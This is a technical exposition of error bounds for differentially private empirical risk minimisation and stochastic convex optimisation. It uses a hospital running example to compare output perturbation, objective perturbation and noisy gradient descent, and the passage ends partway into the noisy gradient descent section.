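# Utility bounds for differentially private empirical risk minimisation and stochastic convex optimisation

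## The two problems, the privacy guarantee and the measure of error

Many standard statistical models, such as logistic regression and the support vector machine, are fitted by minimising a convex function that depends on the data. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. When the data are medical or financial records, publishing the exact minimiser can reveal individual people's records.

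Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one record. Meeting that limit requires randomness, which reduces accuracy. Researchers in private convex optimisation study how much accuracy is lost, given the number of records, the number of parameters and the strength of the privacy guarantee. For the main cases, they now know the answer up to constants or logarithmic factors.

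### Fitting the sample and fitting the population

Suppose a hospital holds $n = 100{,}000$ patient records and wants to predict which patients will need a second admission. Each record $z = (x, y)$ consists of a vector $x$ of $d = 1{,}000$ measurements and a label $y$, which is $+1$ if the patient came back and $-1$ if not. A model is a vector $w$ of $d$ weights from some convex set $W$. Logistic regression scores it on a record by the loss

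$$f(w, z) = \ln\left(1 + e^{-y\langle w, x\rangle}\right),$$

which is small when the weighted sum $\langle w, x\rangle$ has the same sign as $y$ and grows roughly in proportion to the size of the mistake when it does not.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing $w$ to minimise the average loss on the available records, $\hat F(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(w, z_i)$. The excess empirical risk of an output $\hat w$ is $\hat F(\hat w) - \min_{w \in W} \hat F(w)$. But the hospital already knows its old patients' outcomes and wants to predict the next patient's. If patients are independent draws from a distribution $P$, it should therefore aim to minimise the expected loss $F(w) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P} f(w, z)$. Stochastic convex optimisation (SCO) means minimising $F$ from a sample when the loss is convex. The excess population risk of $\hat w$ is $F(\hat w) - \min_{w \in W} F(w)$. Most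 of the bounds below are on the expected values of these two excess risks.

An optimal ERM solution can be a poor SCO solution. Let each record be a list of 10,000 bits, each 1 with probability one half, and let the loss of $w$ be the length of $w$ after deleting the coordinates where the record has a 0. This loss is convex, and $w = 0$ has expected loss zero. In a sample of ten records, any given bit is 0 in all ten with probability 1/1,024, so about ten of the bits are 0 in every record. If $w$ has a 1 in one of those coordinates and 0 everywhere else, its average loss on the sample is zero, the minimum, but its expected loss is one half, because a new record has a 1 in that coordinate half the time.

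The usual way to rule this out is uniform convergence, a bound on the gap between $\hat F$ and $F$ that holds at every $w$ at once. For convex losses in general, this bound is too loose to be useful. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, point to distributions where the best such bound is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is 0.1 for the hospital's numbers, while the best error achievable without privacy is of order $1/\sqrt n$, about 0.003. Uniform convergence does give optimal bounds for logistic regression and other models whose loss depends on $w$ only through one weighted sum.

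### What an exact solution gives away

Publishing the minimiser of a loss sometimes reveals a record exactly. The median of a list of salaries minimises the average distance to them, and for an odd number of salaries it is one of them, so publishing it reveals somebody's pay. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, note that in many dimensions, too, the point with the smallest average distance to the data is typically a data point, because the loss has a kink at each one. They also discuss the support vector machine, a classifier with loss $\max(0, 1 - y\langle w, x\rangle)$. Its solution is a weighted combination of records, and those with $y\langle w, x\rangle > 1$ contribute nothing. The common "dual" form of the solution typically includes $d + 1$ exact records.

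Logistic regression has a smooth loss and its minimiser doesn't copy any record, but releasing the minimiser can leak just as much about a record. If the minimiser lies in the interior of $W$, the gradients of all the records sum to zero there. Someone who knows every record except one can add up the known gradients to find the missing gradient, which equals $-yx/(1 + e^{y\langle w, x\rangle})$, a multiple of the missing patient's measurements. Most models include an intercept, a coordinate equal to 1 for everybody. Dividing the missing gradient by its intercept entry recovers every measurement exactly, and the sign of that entry reveals the label.

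Every deterministic algorithm whose output depends on the data has this problem. If it returns different outputs on two datasets of the same size, then replacing the records of the first with those of the second, one at a time, must change the output at some step. An observer who knows the other records can then tell which of the two records was used.

### Limits on the loss, and why they can all be 1

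One record's influence on the answer depends on the loss, so nearly every result assumes a limit on how fast the loss can change. A loss has Lipschitz constant $L$ if $|f(w,z) - f(w',z)| \le L\|w - w'\|$ for every record $z$ and every pair of points in $W$. This means that no record's gradient is longer than $L$. (At a kink, the slope of any plane that touches the function there and never rises above it serves as the gradient.) The diameter $D$ is the largest distance between two points of $W$. The Lipschitz assumption can fail, and Lowy (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, gives the example of linear regression with squared loss, where $L$ is infinite if the features are unbounded.

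Some results need more. A loss is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes at a bounded rate, $\|\nabla f(w,z) - \nabla f(w',z)\| \le \beta\|w - w'\|$. It is $\lambda$-strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as fast as a parabola:

$$f(w', z) \ge f(w, z) + \langle \nabla f(w,z), w' - w\rangle + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w' - w\|^2.$$

Suppose the hospital rescales every measurement vector to length at most 1. Then the logistic loss has $L = 1$ and $\beta = 1/4$. It is not strongly convex, because moving $w$ at right angles to $x$ leaves the loss unchanged. Adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ makes it strongly convex but shifts the minimiser.

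In the general convex case, $L$ and $D$ affect the excess risk only through their product $LD$. Measuring $w$ in units of $D$ and loss in units of $LD$ makes both constants 1, and the privacy guarantee stays the same because the rescaling does not depend on the data. Multiplying the rescaled excess risk by $LD$ returns it to the original units. The same rescaling changes the strong convexity parameter from $\lambda$ to $\lambda D/L$. This is at most 2, because gradients at two points a distance $D$ apart differ by at least $\lambda D$, while two gradients of length at most $L$ differ by at most $2L$.

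A bound on excess risk is informative only if it is below $LD$, because an algorithm can achieve $LD$ without using the data. Every point of $W$ lies within $D$ of the minimiser, and the loss rises by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so every point has excess risk at most $LD$. The hospital could therefore choose its weights before looking at any patient files, with perfect privacy, and still be within $LD$ of the best.

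### The privacy guarantee

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ by the replacement of one record. A randomised algorithm $A$ satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for all neighbours $S$ and $S'$ and every set $O$ of outcomes,

$$\Pr[A(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S') \in O].$$

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, introduced differential privacy in 2006 under the name $\varepsilon$-indistinguishability. With $\varepsilon = 1$, replacing one patient's record can make any outcome at most about 2.72 times as likely.

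Approximate differential privacy adds a small slack $\delta$ to the right-hand side. This slack has to be well below $1/n$, because an algorithm that publishes one record chosen at random satisfies the guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/n$. Replacing a single record changes the probability of any set of outcomes by at most $1/n$, yet the algorithm publishes someone's record every time it runs. For the hospital in the running example, $1/n$ is one in 100,000 and $\delta$ is set to one in a million.

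A finer accounting starts from the privacy loss $Z$, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the observed output under $S$ and its probability under $S'$. Under pure privacy $Z$ never exceeds $\varepsilon$. Under approximate privacy, roughly speaking, it exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proposed controlling the whole distribution of $Z$ with a single parameter $\rho$. An algorithm satisfies $\rho$-zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) if

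$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ}\right] \le e^{t(t+1)\rho} \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0,$$

so that the tail of $Z$ is no heavier than that of a Gaussian with mean $\rho$ and variance $2\rho$. Large privacy losses are possible but become very unlikely very fast.

zCDP is weaker than pure privacy and stronger than approximate privacy. Pure privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$ implies zCDP with $\rho = \varepsilon^2/2$, and zCDP implies approximate privacy with $\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$ for every $\delta > 0$. For a target $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the sufficient value $\rho = \left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta) + \varepsilon} - \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}\right)^2$, which is about 0.0175 for $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$.

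### Adding noise and adding up the cost

The simplest private algorithm computes a quantity $q(S)$ and adds noise to it. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of $q$, the largest change in $q$ when one record is replaced. The Laplace mechanism uses the sensitivity $\Delta_1$, which measures this change by summing the absolute changes over all coordinates. It adds independent noise with density proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|u|/\Delta_1}$ to each coordinate. This satisfies pure privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$ because replacing one record shifts the output density by at most $\Delta_1$ in total, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

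The Gaussian mechanism uses the Euclidean sensitivity $\Delta_2$ and adds normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each coordinate. It satisfies zCDP with

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta_2^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

because two normal distributions whose centres lie close together, relative to their width, are hard to tell apart. Practitioners often quote the ratio $\sigma/\Delta_2$, the noise multiplier, and *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* gives the same conversion in those terms. The Gaussian mechanism can never satisfy pure privacy, since its privacy loss has no upper limit.

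The difference between the two shows up in the average gradient $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla f(w, z_i)$ at a fixed $w$. Each record's gradient has length at most 1, so replacing one record moves the average by at most $2L/n = 0.00002$ in Euclidean length. The sum of the absolute changes in its coordinates can be $\sqrt d$ times larger, about 0.0006. With $\rho = 0.0175$, the conversion in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) gives a noise multiplier of about 5.35, so the Gaussian noise vector over 1,000 coordinates is about 0.0034 long. The Laplace noise vector at $\varepsilon = 1$ is about 0.028 long, eight times as long. The length grows like $\sqrt d$ for Gaussian noise and like $d$ for Laplace noise, and the best possible errors under approximate and pure privacy have the same gap.

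Optimisation algorithms usually look at the data many times, so the costs have to add up in some known way. For pure privacy the rule is plain addition: $k$ steps with parameters $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_k$ together satisfy pure privacy with parameter $\sum_j \varepsilon_j$. Steinke shows that nothing better holds in general, and also why the rule is so pessimistic. With Laplace noise, the worst case occurs only if all $k$ noise draws fall on the same side, which has probability $2^{-k}$. Ignoring events of probability $\delta$ gives the advanced composition rule,

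$$\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \varepsilon_j^2 + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)\sum_j \varepsilon_j^2}.$$

A thousand steps at $\varepsilon_j = 0.01$ cost 10 by plain addition and about 1.7 by this rule with $\delta = 10^{-6}$.

Composition is simpler still under zCDP, because the $\rho$ values add. The sum is exact for Gaussian noise, where advanced composition gives a looser bound. By contrast, Bun and Steinke point out that finding the tightest guarantee for many steps with differing $\varepsilon_j$ and $\delta_j$ is #P-hard, and so intractable in practice. The $\rho$ values still add when each step depends on the outputs of earlier ones, as in gradient descent. Computing on a private output without going back to the data does not weaken the guarantee.

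### The best possible errors

The running example is now complete: $n = 100{,}000$, $d = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $L = D = 1$. For the hospital, $D = 1$ could mean weights in a ball of radius one half around zero, where every model's loss on every patient lies between 0.47 and 0.97. The optimal rates, with constants dropped, are these:

| Problem | Guarantee | Optimal excess risk | Running example |
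|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | pure | $LD\,\dfrac{d}{\varepsilon n}$ | 0.01 |
| ERM | approximate | $LD\,\dfrac{\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}$ | 0.0012 |
| SCO | pure | $LD\left(\dfrac{1}{\sqrt n} + \dfrac{d}{\varepsilon n}\right)$ | 0.0032 + 0.01 |
| SCO | approximate | $LD\left(\dfrac{1}{\sqrt n} + \dfrac{\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}\right)$ | 0.0032 + 0.0012 |

The ERM rates date from 2014, when Bassily and colleagues reached the pure rate by sampling a solution at random and the approximate rate by noisy gradient descent. They also proved lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. Their figures are $n$ times larger than the table's because they sum losses over records instead of averaging them. Their approximate bound also had extra logarithmic factors, and the table shows the simpler form that later analyses support. Bassily and colleagues proved the approximate SCO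 rate in 2019. They extended their guarantee from the sample to the population through uniform stability, a limit on how much one training record can change the loss on any point. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, Koren and Talwar, 2020) then reached the same rate with far less computation. For pure SCO, Lowy's rate for heavy-tailed data approaches the table's entry, up to logarithmic factors, as the tail assumption tightens towards bounded gradients.

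Without privacy, ERM has no error, so its entire rate comes from the privacy requirement and grows with the dimension however large $n$ is. SCO has a sampling term $1/\sqrt n$ even without privacy, so the question is whether the privacy term is larger. Under approximate privacy it is smaller as long as $d\ln(1/\delta) < \varepsilon^2 n$, which for the hospital means up to about 7,200 measurements per patient. At 1,000 measurements, privacy adds a little over a third to the sampling error. Under pure privacy the two terms are equal at $d = \varepsilon\sqrt n$, about 316, so at the hospital's 1,000 measurements the privacy term is about three times the sampling term. The pure bound reaches $LD$, and so becomes trivial, at 100,000 measurements, and the approximate bound does so at roughly 700 million.

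## Adding noise to the solution or to the objective

The exact minimiser of a loss can reveal a record. The simplest fix is output perturbation, which fits the model and then adds random noise to the fitted weights. Objective perturbation adds a random linear term to the average loss and releases the exact minimiser of the sum. Both methods draw their noise once and use an ordinary solver for the optimisation. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate analysed both in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2011).

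### How far one record can move the minimiser

Output perturbation must add enough noise to hide the largest shift in the solution that changing one record can cause, and without further assumptions that shift can be very large. For example, if 51 of 101 salaries are 0 and the other 50 are 1, the median is 0, but changing one salary from 0 to 1 makes the median 1. The same can happen with a million and one salaries, so collecting more data does not help.

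A penalty on large weights does. Let $\hat F_\lambda(w; S) = \hat F(w; S) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ be the penalised average loss on dataset $S$. Suppose $S'$ replaces record $z$ by $z'$, and let $w$ and $w'$ be the minimisers for $S$ and $S'$. Because the penalised loss is $\lambda$-strongly convex, its value at any point exceeds its minimum by at least $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the squared distance to the minimiser. Applying this to both datasets gives

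$$\hat F_\lambda(w'; S) - \hat F_\lambda(w; S) \ge \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w - w'\|^2, \qquad \hat F_\lambda(w; S') - \hat F_\lambda(w'; S') \ge \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w - w'\|^2.$$

When the two inequalities are added, the penalties and the $n-1$ shared records cancel, leaving

$$\tfrac{1}{n}\big[f(w', z) - f(w, z) + f(w, z') - f(w', z')\big] \ge \lambda\|w - w'\|^2.$$

Each record's loss changes by at most $L\|w - w'\|$ between the two points, so the left side is at most $\frac{2L}{n}\|w - w'\|$. Dividing by $\lambda\|w - w'\|$ gives the sensitivity of the minimiser:

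$$\|w - w'\| \le \frac{2L}{\lambda n}.$$

Chaudhuri and colleagues proved this bound for differentiable losses by comparing gradients. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) compared function values instead, so their argument also covers non-differentiable losses, such as the hinge loss of the support vector machine. They used only one of the two inequalities above and got a bound of $4L/(\lambda n)$.

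### The price of noise on the solution

For pure privacy, output perturbation adds a noise vector $b$ with density proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon\|b\|/\Delta}$, where $\Delta = 2L/(\lambda n)$. Its direction is uniform and its average length is $d\Delta/\varepsilon$. For approximate privacy, the noise is Gaussian, with length about $\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}\,\Delta/\varepsilon$. If the noisy weights fall outside $W$, moving them to the nearest point of $W$ preserves the privacy guarantee and does not increase their distance from the minimiser.

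The released weights have two sources of error. The noise raises the average loss by at most $L$ times its length, and the penalty shifts the minimiser, which costs at most $\frac{\lambda}{2}D^2$ if $W$ contains the origin. With constants dropped, the excess empirical risk under approximate privacy is at most

$$\frac{L^2\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}}{\lambda\varepsilon n} + \lambda D^2.$$

A larger $\lambda$ reduces the noise but moves the minimiser further from the one the hospital wants. The optimal rate, in units of $LD$, is $r = \sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}/(\varepsilon n)$. Ignoring constants, the two errors balance at $\lambda = (L/D)\sqrt r$, where the total error is $LD\sqrt r$. In the running example $r$ is 0.0012, so the error is about 0.034, nearly thirty times the optimal error and ten times the sampling term. Keeping the constants, with weights in a ball of radius one half, gives a similar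 bound of 0.041.

Under pure privacy, the same calculation gives $LD\sqrt{d/(\varepsilon n)}$, or 0.1. Wu and colleagues proved a population-risk bound of this form for every convex Lipschitz loss on a bounded set, up to a logarithmic factor and a factor that depends on the failure probability.

Multiplying $L$ by the length of the noise overestimates the increase in a smooth loss. A smooth function is nearly flat around a minimiser inside $W$, so moving a distance $s$ from it increases the loss by only about $\beta s^2/2$. Repeating the balance with this smaller increase gives an error of order $r^{2/3}$, about 0.011 in the running example when $\beta = 1$. The sample size that Chaudhuri and colleagues require for output perturbation has the same two-thirds power. A later section shows that repeating output perturbation in phases, with a growing penalty, closes the remaining gap.

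### Noise inside the objective

Objective perturbation releases

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \; \hat F(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\langle b, w\rangle,$$

where $b$ is a random vector drawn before the optimisation starts. The extra term tilts the loss surface slightly in a random direction.

The privacy proof starts from the output and works backwards. At the minimiser of a differentiable function with no constraints the gradient is zero, so

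$$b = -\sum_i \nabla f(\hat w, z_i) - n\lambda \hat w.$$

For a fixed dataset, each output $\hat w$ therefore comes from exactly one noise vector, which can be written $b_S(\hat w)$. The change-of-variables formula gives the probability density of the output:

$$p_S(\hat w) = p_{\text{noise}}\big(b_S(\hat w)\big)\cdot\left|\det \frac{\partial b_S}{\partial \hat w}\right|.$$

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the map from outputs to noise vectors, and its determinant measures how much that map stretches volume. The privacy proof bounds the ratio of each factor between two neighbouring datasets.

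Replacing $z$ by $z'$ changes $b_S(\hat w)$ by the difference of two gradients, whose length is at most $2L$. If the noise density is proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon'\|b\|/(2L)}$, the noise factor is therefore at most $e^{\varepsilon'}$.

Up to sign, the Jacobian is $n\lambda I$ plus the sum of the records' Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives of their losses. In a generalised linear model such as logistic regression, the loss depends on $w$ only through $\langle w, x\rangle$, so each Hessian is a multiple of $xx^\top$ and has rank one. Smoothness bounds its nonzero eigenvalue by $\beta$, and the penalty makes every eigenvalue of the rest of the sum at least $n\lambda$. Adding one record's Hessian therefore multiplies the Jacobian's determinant by a number between 1 and $1 + \beta/(n\lambda)$.

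Chaudhuri and colleagues bounded the ratio of determinants by $(1 + \beta/(n\lambda))^2$, so their algorithm sets

$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon - 2\ln\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{n\lambda}\right).$$

If this is not positive, the algorithm increases the penalty and uses $\varepsilon' = \varepsilon/2$. Watkins and Arora (2026) showed in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* that one logarithm is enough. They compared each determinant with the determinant for the $n-1$ shared records, as in the previous paragraph, so the ratio is at most $1 + \beta/(n\lambda)$.

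For the hospital, with $\beta = 1/4$ and $\lambda = 0.0012$, one logarithm uses about 0.002 of the privacy budget. If a record's Hessian had full rank, the same argument would give one such factor for each of the 1,000 dimensions, and the total would be about 2, more than the whole budget.

A kink in the loss breaks the proof at an earlier step, because many noise vectors then lead to the same output. In the median example, with a penalty and a random tilt, the slope of the total loss jumps at each salary, so an interval of tilts puts the minimum exactly on that salary. The algorithm therefore publishes somebody's exact salary with positive probability, and replacing that person's record reduces the probability of that output to zero.

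### Why the tilt costs less

Let $w_\lambda$ be the minimiser without the tilt. Since $\hat w$ minimises the tilted function, its penalised loss exceeds that of $w_\lambda$ by at most $\frac{\|b\|}{n}\|\hat w - w_\lambda\|$. By strong convexity the distance $\|\hat w - w_\lambda\|$ is at most $\|b\|/(\lambda n)$. Including the cost of the penalty, the excess empirical risk is at most

$$\frac{\|b\|^2}{\lambda n^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}D^2.$$

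For the same $\lambda$, the bound on the distance moved is about the same in objective perturbation as in output perturbation. The error per unit of distance is $\|b\|/n$ in objective perturbation, about 0.0012 in the running example, compared with $L = 1$ in output perturbation. Choosing $\lambda = \|b\|/(nD)$ makes the total error of objective perturbation about $D\|b\|/n$.

The length of $b$ is about $Ld/\varepsilon$ under pure privacy. In 2012, Kifer, Smith and Thakurta extended the method to Gaussian noise and approximate privacy, which gives a length of about $L\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}/\varepsilon$. The resulting errors, $LDd/(\varepsilon n)$ and $LD\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}/(\varepsilon n)$, are the optimal rates for ERM.

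Bassily and colleagues state these rates for smooth losses under the condition $\lambda \ge \beta/(2\varepsilon n)$. With the choice of $\lambda$ above and Gaussian noise, the condition allows any $\beta$ up to about 235 in the running example, which covers logistic regression, for which $\beta = 1/4$. A loss that is already $\lambda$-strongly convex needs no extra penalty if its curvature is large enough relative to $\beta/\varepsilon$. Its error is $L^2 d\ln(1/\delta)/(\lambda\varepsilon^2n^2)$ under approximate privacy.

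Chaudhuri and colleagues also bounded the population risk for linear classifiers. Solving their sample-size condition for the error gives a sampling term of order $1/\sqrt n$ plus a privacy term of order $d\ln d/(\varepsilon n)$. So in 2011 they had the optimal rate for SCO under pure differential privacy, up to a logarithm, for smooth linear models. The question was still open for general convex losses.

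### Smoothing the kink first

This theory does not cover the support vector machine or the median, because their losses have kinks. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggested replacing the kink with a short parabola, which statisticians call Huberisation, and running objective perturbation on the smoothed loss. Bassily and colleagues proved that this approach cannot reach the optimal error for ERM, whatever the width of the parabola.

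Their example has a single weight $w$ between $-2$ and $2$ and the loss $\max(0, t)$ with $t = y - xw$, where $x$ and $y$ lie between $-1$ and $1$. Huberisation with width $h$ replaces the loss by

$$\frac{t^2}{4h} + \frac{t}{2} + \frac{h}{4} \quad \text{for } |t| \le h.$$

The second derivative of the parabola is $1/(2h)$, so the privacy condition requires $\lambda$ to be at least $1/(4\varepsilon hn)$. A narrow parabola therefore needs a heavy penalty, while a wide one distorts the loss, and each problem causes high error on a different dataset.

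For the wide parabola, let a third of the records have loss $\max(0, 1 + w)$ and the rest $\max(0, -1 - w)$. The average loss is zero at $w = -1$. The smoothed loss has its minimum at $-1 + h/3$, where the true average loss is $h/9$, and the penalty pulls the answer further from $-1$.

For the narrow parabola, let the losses be $\max(0, 1 + w)$ and $\max(0, 1 - w)$, with $1/(16h)$ more records of the second kind. Between the kinks the average loss falls with slope $1/(16hn)$ as $w$ increases, so the true minimiser is $w = 1$. Adding the penalty moves the minimiser to $w = \varepsilon/4$. When $h$ is small, the noise barely moves it from there, and the excess loss is of order $1/(hn)$.

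The theorem assumes that $\varepsilon$ is a constant below 1 and that $\delta$ is at least of order $1/n^4$. For every $h$, some dataset then has expected excess empirical risk of order at least

$$\min\left\{1, \max\left(h, \frac{1}{hn}\right)\right\} \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 100,000 records this is about 0.003, while the optimal error for a single weight is about 0.00004. The introduction to the same paper gives two larger figures, which after averaging amount to $\sqrt{d/n}/\varepsilon$ and a constant, but the appendix proves $1/\sqrt n$.

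For linear models, the added error is limited. Smoothing changes the loss by at most $h/4$, and the forced penalty adds about $1/(\varepsilon hn)$, so $h = 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon n}$ gives a total error of order $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon n} + \sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}/(\varepsilon n)$. For a support vector machine with the hospital's numbers, the two terms are 0.0032 and 0.0012. The extra 0.0032 is a serious increase in error for ERM, but for SCO it is no larger than the sampling term when $\varepsilon = 1$.

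### The experiments of 2011

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested both methods under pure privacy on two datasets. Adult contains census-style records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. After cleaning, it had 45,220 records with 105 features. KDDCup99 describes network connections, and the task is to detect denial-of-service attacks. They used 70,000 randomly chosen records from it, with 119 features. Always predicting the more common label gives an error rate of about 25% on Adult and about 20% on KDDCup99.

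They trained logistic regression and a Huberised support vector machine with $h = 0.5$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the lowest test errors over the penalties they tried were these:

| Dataset and model | Not private | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 15.3% | 24.0% | 21.6% |
| Adult, support vector machine | 15.2% | 23.8% | 20.5% |
| KDDCup99, logistic regression | 0.16% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
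| KDDCup99, support vector machine | 0.13% | 0.92% | 0.64% |

Objective perturbation did better than output perturbation in every comparison, but on Adult it closed less than half of the gap between the constant answer and the non-private model. Output perturbation was only slightly better than the constant answer there. The best penalties for the private methods were far larger than those for non-private fitting. On Adult the best non-private penalty was $10^{-7}$, and both private methods did worse than the constant answer with that penalty.

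These figures slightly overstate how well the private methods perform, because the best penalty was chosen by looking at the errors, and $\varepsilon$ does not cover that choice. The paper also gives a private way to choose the penalty. It trains one model per candidate penalty on separate parts of the data, counts each model's mistakes on a further part, and picks a model at random, with much higher probability for models that make fewer mistakes. Adult was too small for this method. On KDDCup99, with $\varepsilon$ equal to 0.01 and 0.05, objective perturbation again beat output perturbation at every sample size tested.

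Fixing the penalty in advance from the theory avoids the need for private tuning. Wu and colleagues tested this on linear regression models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin from medical records. An earlier private method had given unacceptable accuracy even at $\varepsilon = 5$. Output perturbation gave accurate models at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ with private tuning and at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ with the penalty fixed in advance. The more accurate models also made it easier to infer a patient's genetic markers from the patient's dose and other details. Differential privacy limits how much including a patient's record changes what the model reveals, but it does not prevent inferences from patterns that hold across the population.

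### Exact errors when the dimension grows with the data

When $d$ is about as large as $n$, every bound is a constant, so rates that omit constants are of little use. *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime* (Dwork, Tankala and Zhang, 2025) calculates the exact errors in the limit where $d/n$ tends to a fixed number $\gamma$. The privacy guarantee holds for any data, but the error formulas assume random features, for example independent entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt d$, and labels that follow a linear or logistic model.

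Their version of objective perturbation sums the losses instead of averaging them, and adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ and a random linear term of strength $\nu$. For linear regression with a Huberised loss, the average squared error per weight converges to the solution of two equations in two unknowns. The equations simplify when the loss approaches the squared loss and $\lambda$ approaches zero. If the labels have noise variance $s^2$ and $\gamma < 1$, the error tends to

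$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,s^2 + \frac{\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,\nu^2.$$

The second term is the error added by the random tilt. Its coefficient is about 0.0001 at the hospital's ratio of $\gamma = 0.01$, 2 at $\gamma = 0.5$, and 810 at $\gamma = 0.9$. With more weights than records, the error is infinite for any $\nu > 0$, because in some directions the data don't limit how far the tilt can move the weights.

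This limit helps to explain the equations, but it is not a usable setting, because the privacy guarantee disappears with the penalty. For generalised linear models, and for neighbours that differ by adding or removing one record, the paper proves zCDP with

$$\rho = \ln\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\right) + \frac{L^2}{2\nu^2} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{L}{\nu}.$$

The logarithm comes from the Jacobian and grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks.

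The same simplified equations predict a spike in the training error at $n = d$ only when $\nu > 0$. Without the tilt ($\nu = 0$), the average squared residual is zero up to $n = d$ and then rises steadily towards $s^2$. With the tilt, it grows like $1/|\gamma - 1|$ as $n$ approaches $d$ from either side.

Dwork and colleagues also compared objective perturbation with output perturbation, whose noise adds $\nu^2$ to the non-private error. In both Huber and logistic regression, neither method was better for every value of $d/n$ at many privacy levels. The comparison depends on the privacy bounds used to set the noise, but it shows that the 2011 ranking does not always hold.

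### Releasing an approximate minimiser

The change-of-variables proof assumes that the solver finds the exact minimiser of the tilted objective, but in practice solvers stop before reaching it. The usual fix is to add a second, smaller amount of Gaussian noise to the approximate solution. Iyengar and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as Approximate Minima Perturbation, and Bassily, Feldman and colleagues used a similar step the same year.

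Watkins and Arora proved in October 2026 that ordinary gradient descent can do without the second dose. Their algorithm draws one Gaussian vector $z$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, starts at $w_0 = 0$, and repeats

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\big(\nabla \hat F_\lambda(w_k) + z\big)$$

for $N$ steps before releasing $w_N$. The vector $z$ plays the part of $b/n$. The proof shows that, after enough steps, different tilts within a large ball still lead to different outputs, so one can change variables from $z$ to $w_N$ without ever reaching the minimiser. The required number of steps is about twice the ratio of the smoothness of $\hat F_\lambda$ to its strong convexity, times a logarithm.

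The result covers generalised linear models with a squared penalty, bounded features and no constraint on the weights. The loss must have bounded first and second derivatives, and its second derivative must change at a bounded rate. The logistic loss meets these conditions, but the hinge loss does not. Neither does the Huberised hinge loss, whose second derivative jumps where the parabola begins. The starting point must not depend on $z$. Watkins and Arora give an example where starting at a multiple of $z$ cancels the noise exactly and makes the output deterministic.

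Their risk bound separates the sources of error. For any fixed competitor $\bar w$, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ over the sample and on average over the noise,

$$F(w_N) - F(\bar w) \le \frac{d\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{16L^2(32 + \ln(1/\alpha))}{\lambda n} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\bar w\|^2 + 2\,\mathcal{E}_N.$$

The terms are the error from the tilt, the sampling error, the bias from the penalty and the error from stopping after $N$ steps. The last term, $\mathcal{E}_N$, shrinks geometrically with $N$.

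With $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ set for a target $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the bound has the same form as the optimal SCO rate under approximate privacy. For the hospital, with competitors of length at most one half and $\alpha = 0.01$, the privacy part of the bound is about 0.01 and the sampling part about 0.054. The constants in the bound make the sampling part much larger than $1/\sqrt n$. About 70 steps are enough to satisfy the privacy condition. In the paper's own example, with a million records, 10,000 features and the much smaller penalty of 0.01, the main theorem requires 1,319 steps, and a sharper version of the certificate requires 519.

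## Noisy gradient descent

Unlike output and objective perturbation, noisy gradient descent adds fresh noise to the gradient at every step. Its privacy proof therefore requires only a bound on the norm of each record's gradient, not strong convexity. In 2014, Bassily and colleagues proved a guarantee for it that holds for every convex Lipschitz loss, including the absolute loss used to estimate the median and the hinge loss used in support vector machines.

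### The algorithm of 2014

The algorithm starts at any point of $W$. At each step it draws one record $z$ at random, computes the gradient of that record's loss at the current weights, adds a Gaussian vector $b_t$, takes a step, and moves the result to the nearest point of $W$:

$$w_{t+1} = \Pi_W\Big(w_t - \eta_t\big(\nabla f(w_t, z) + b_t\big)\Big).$$

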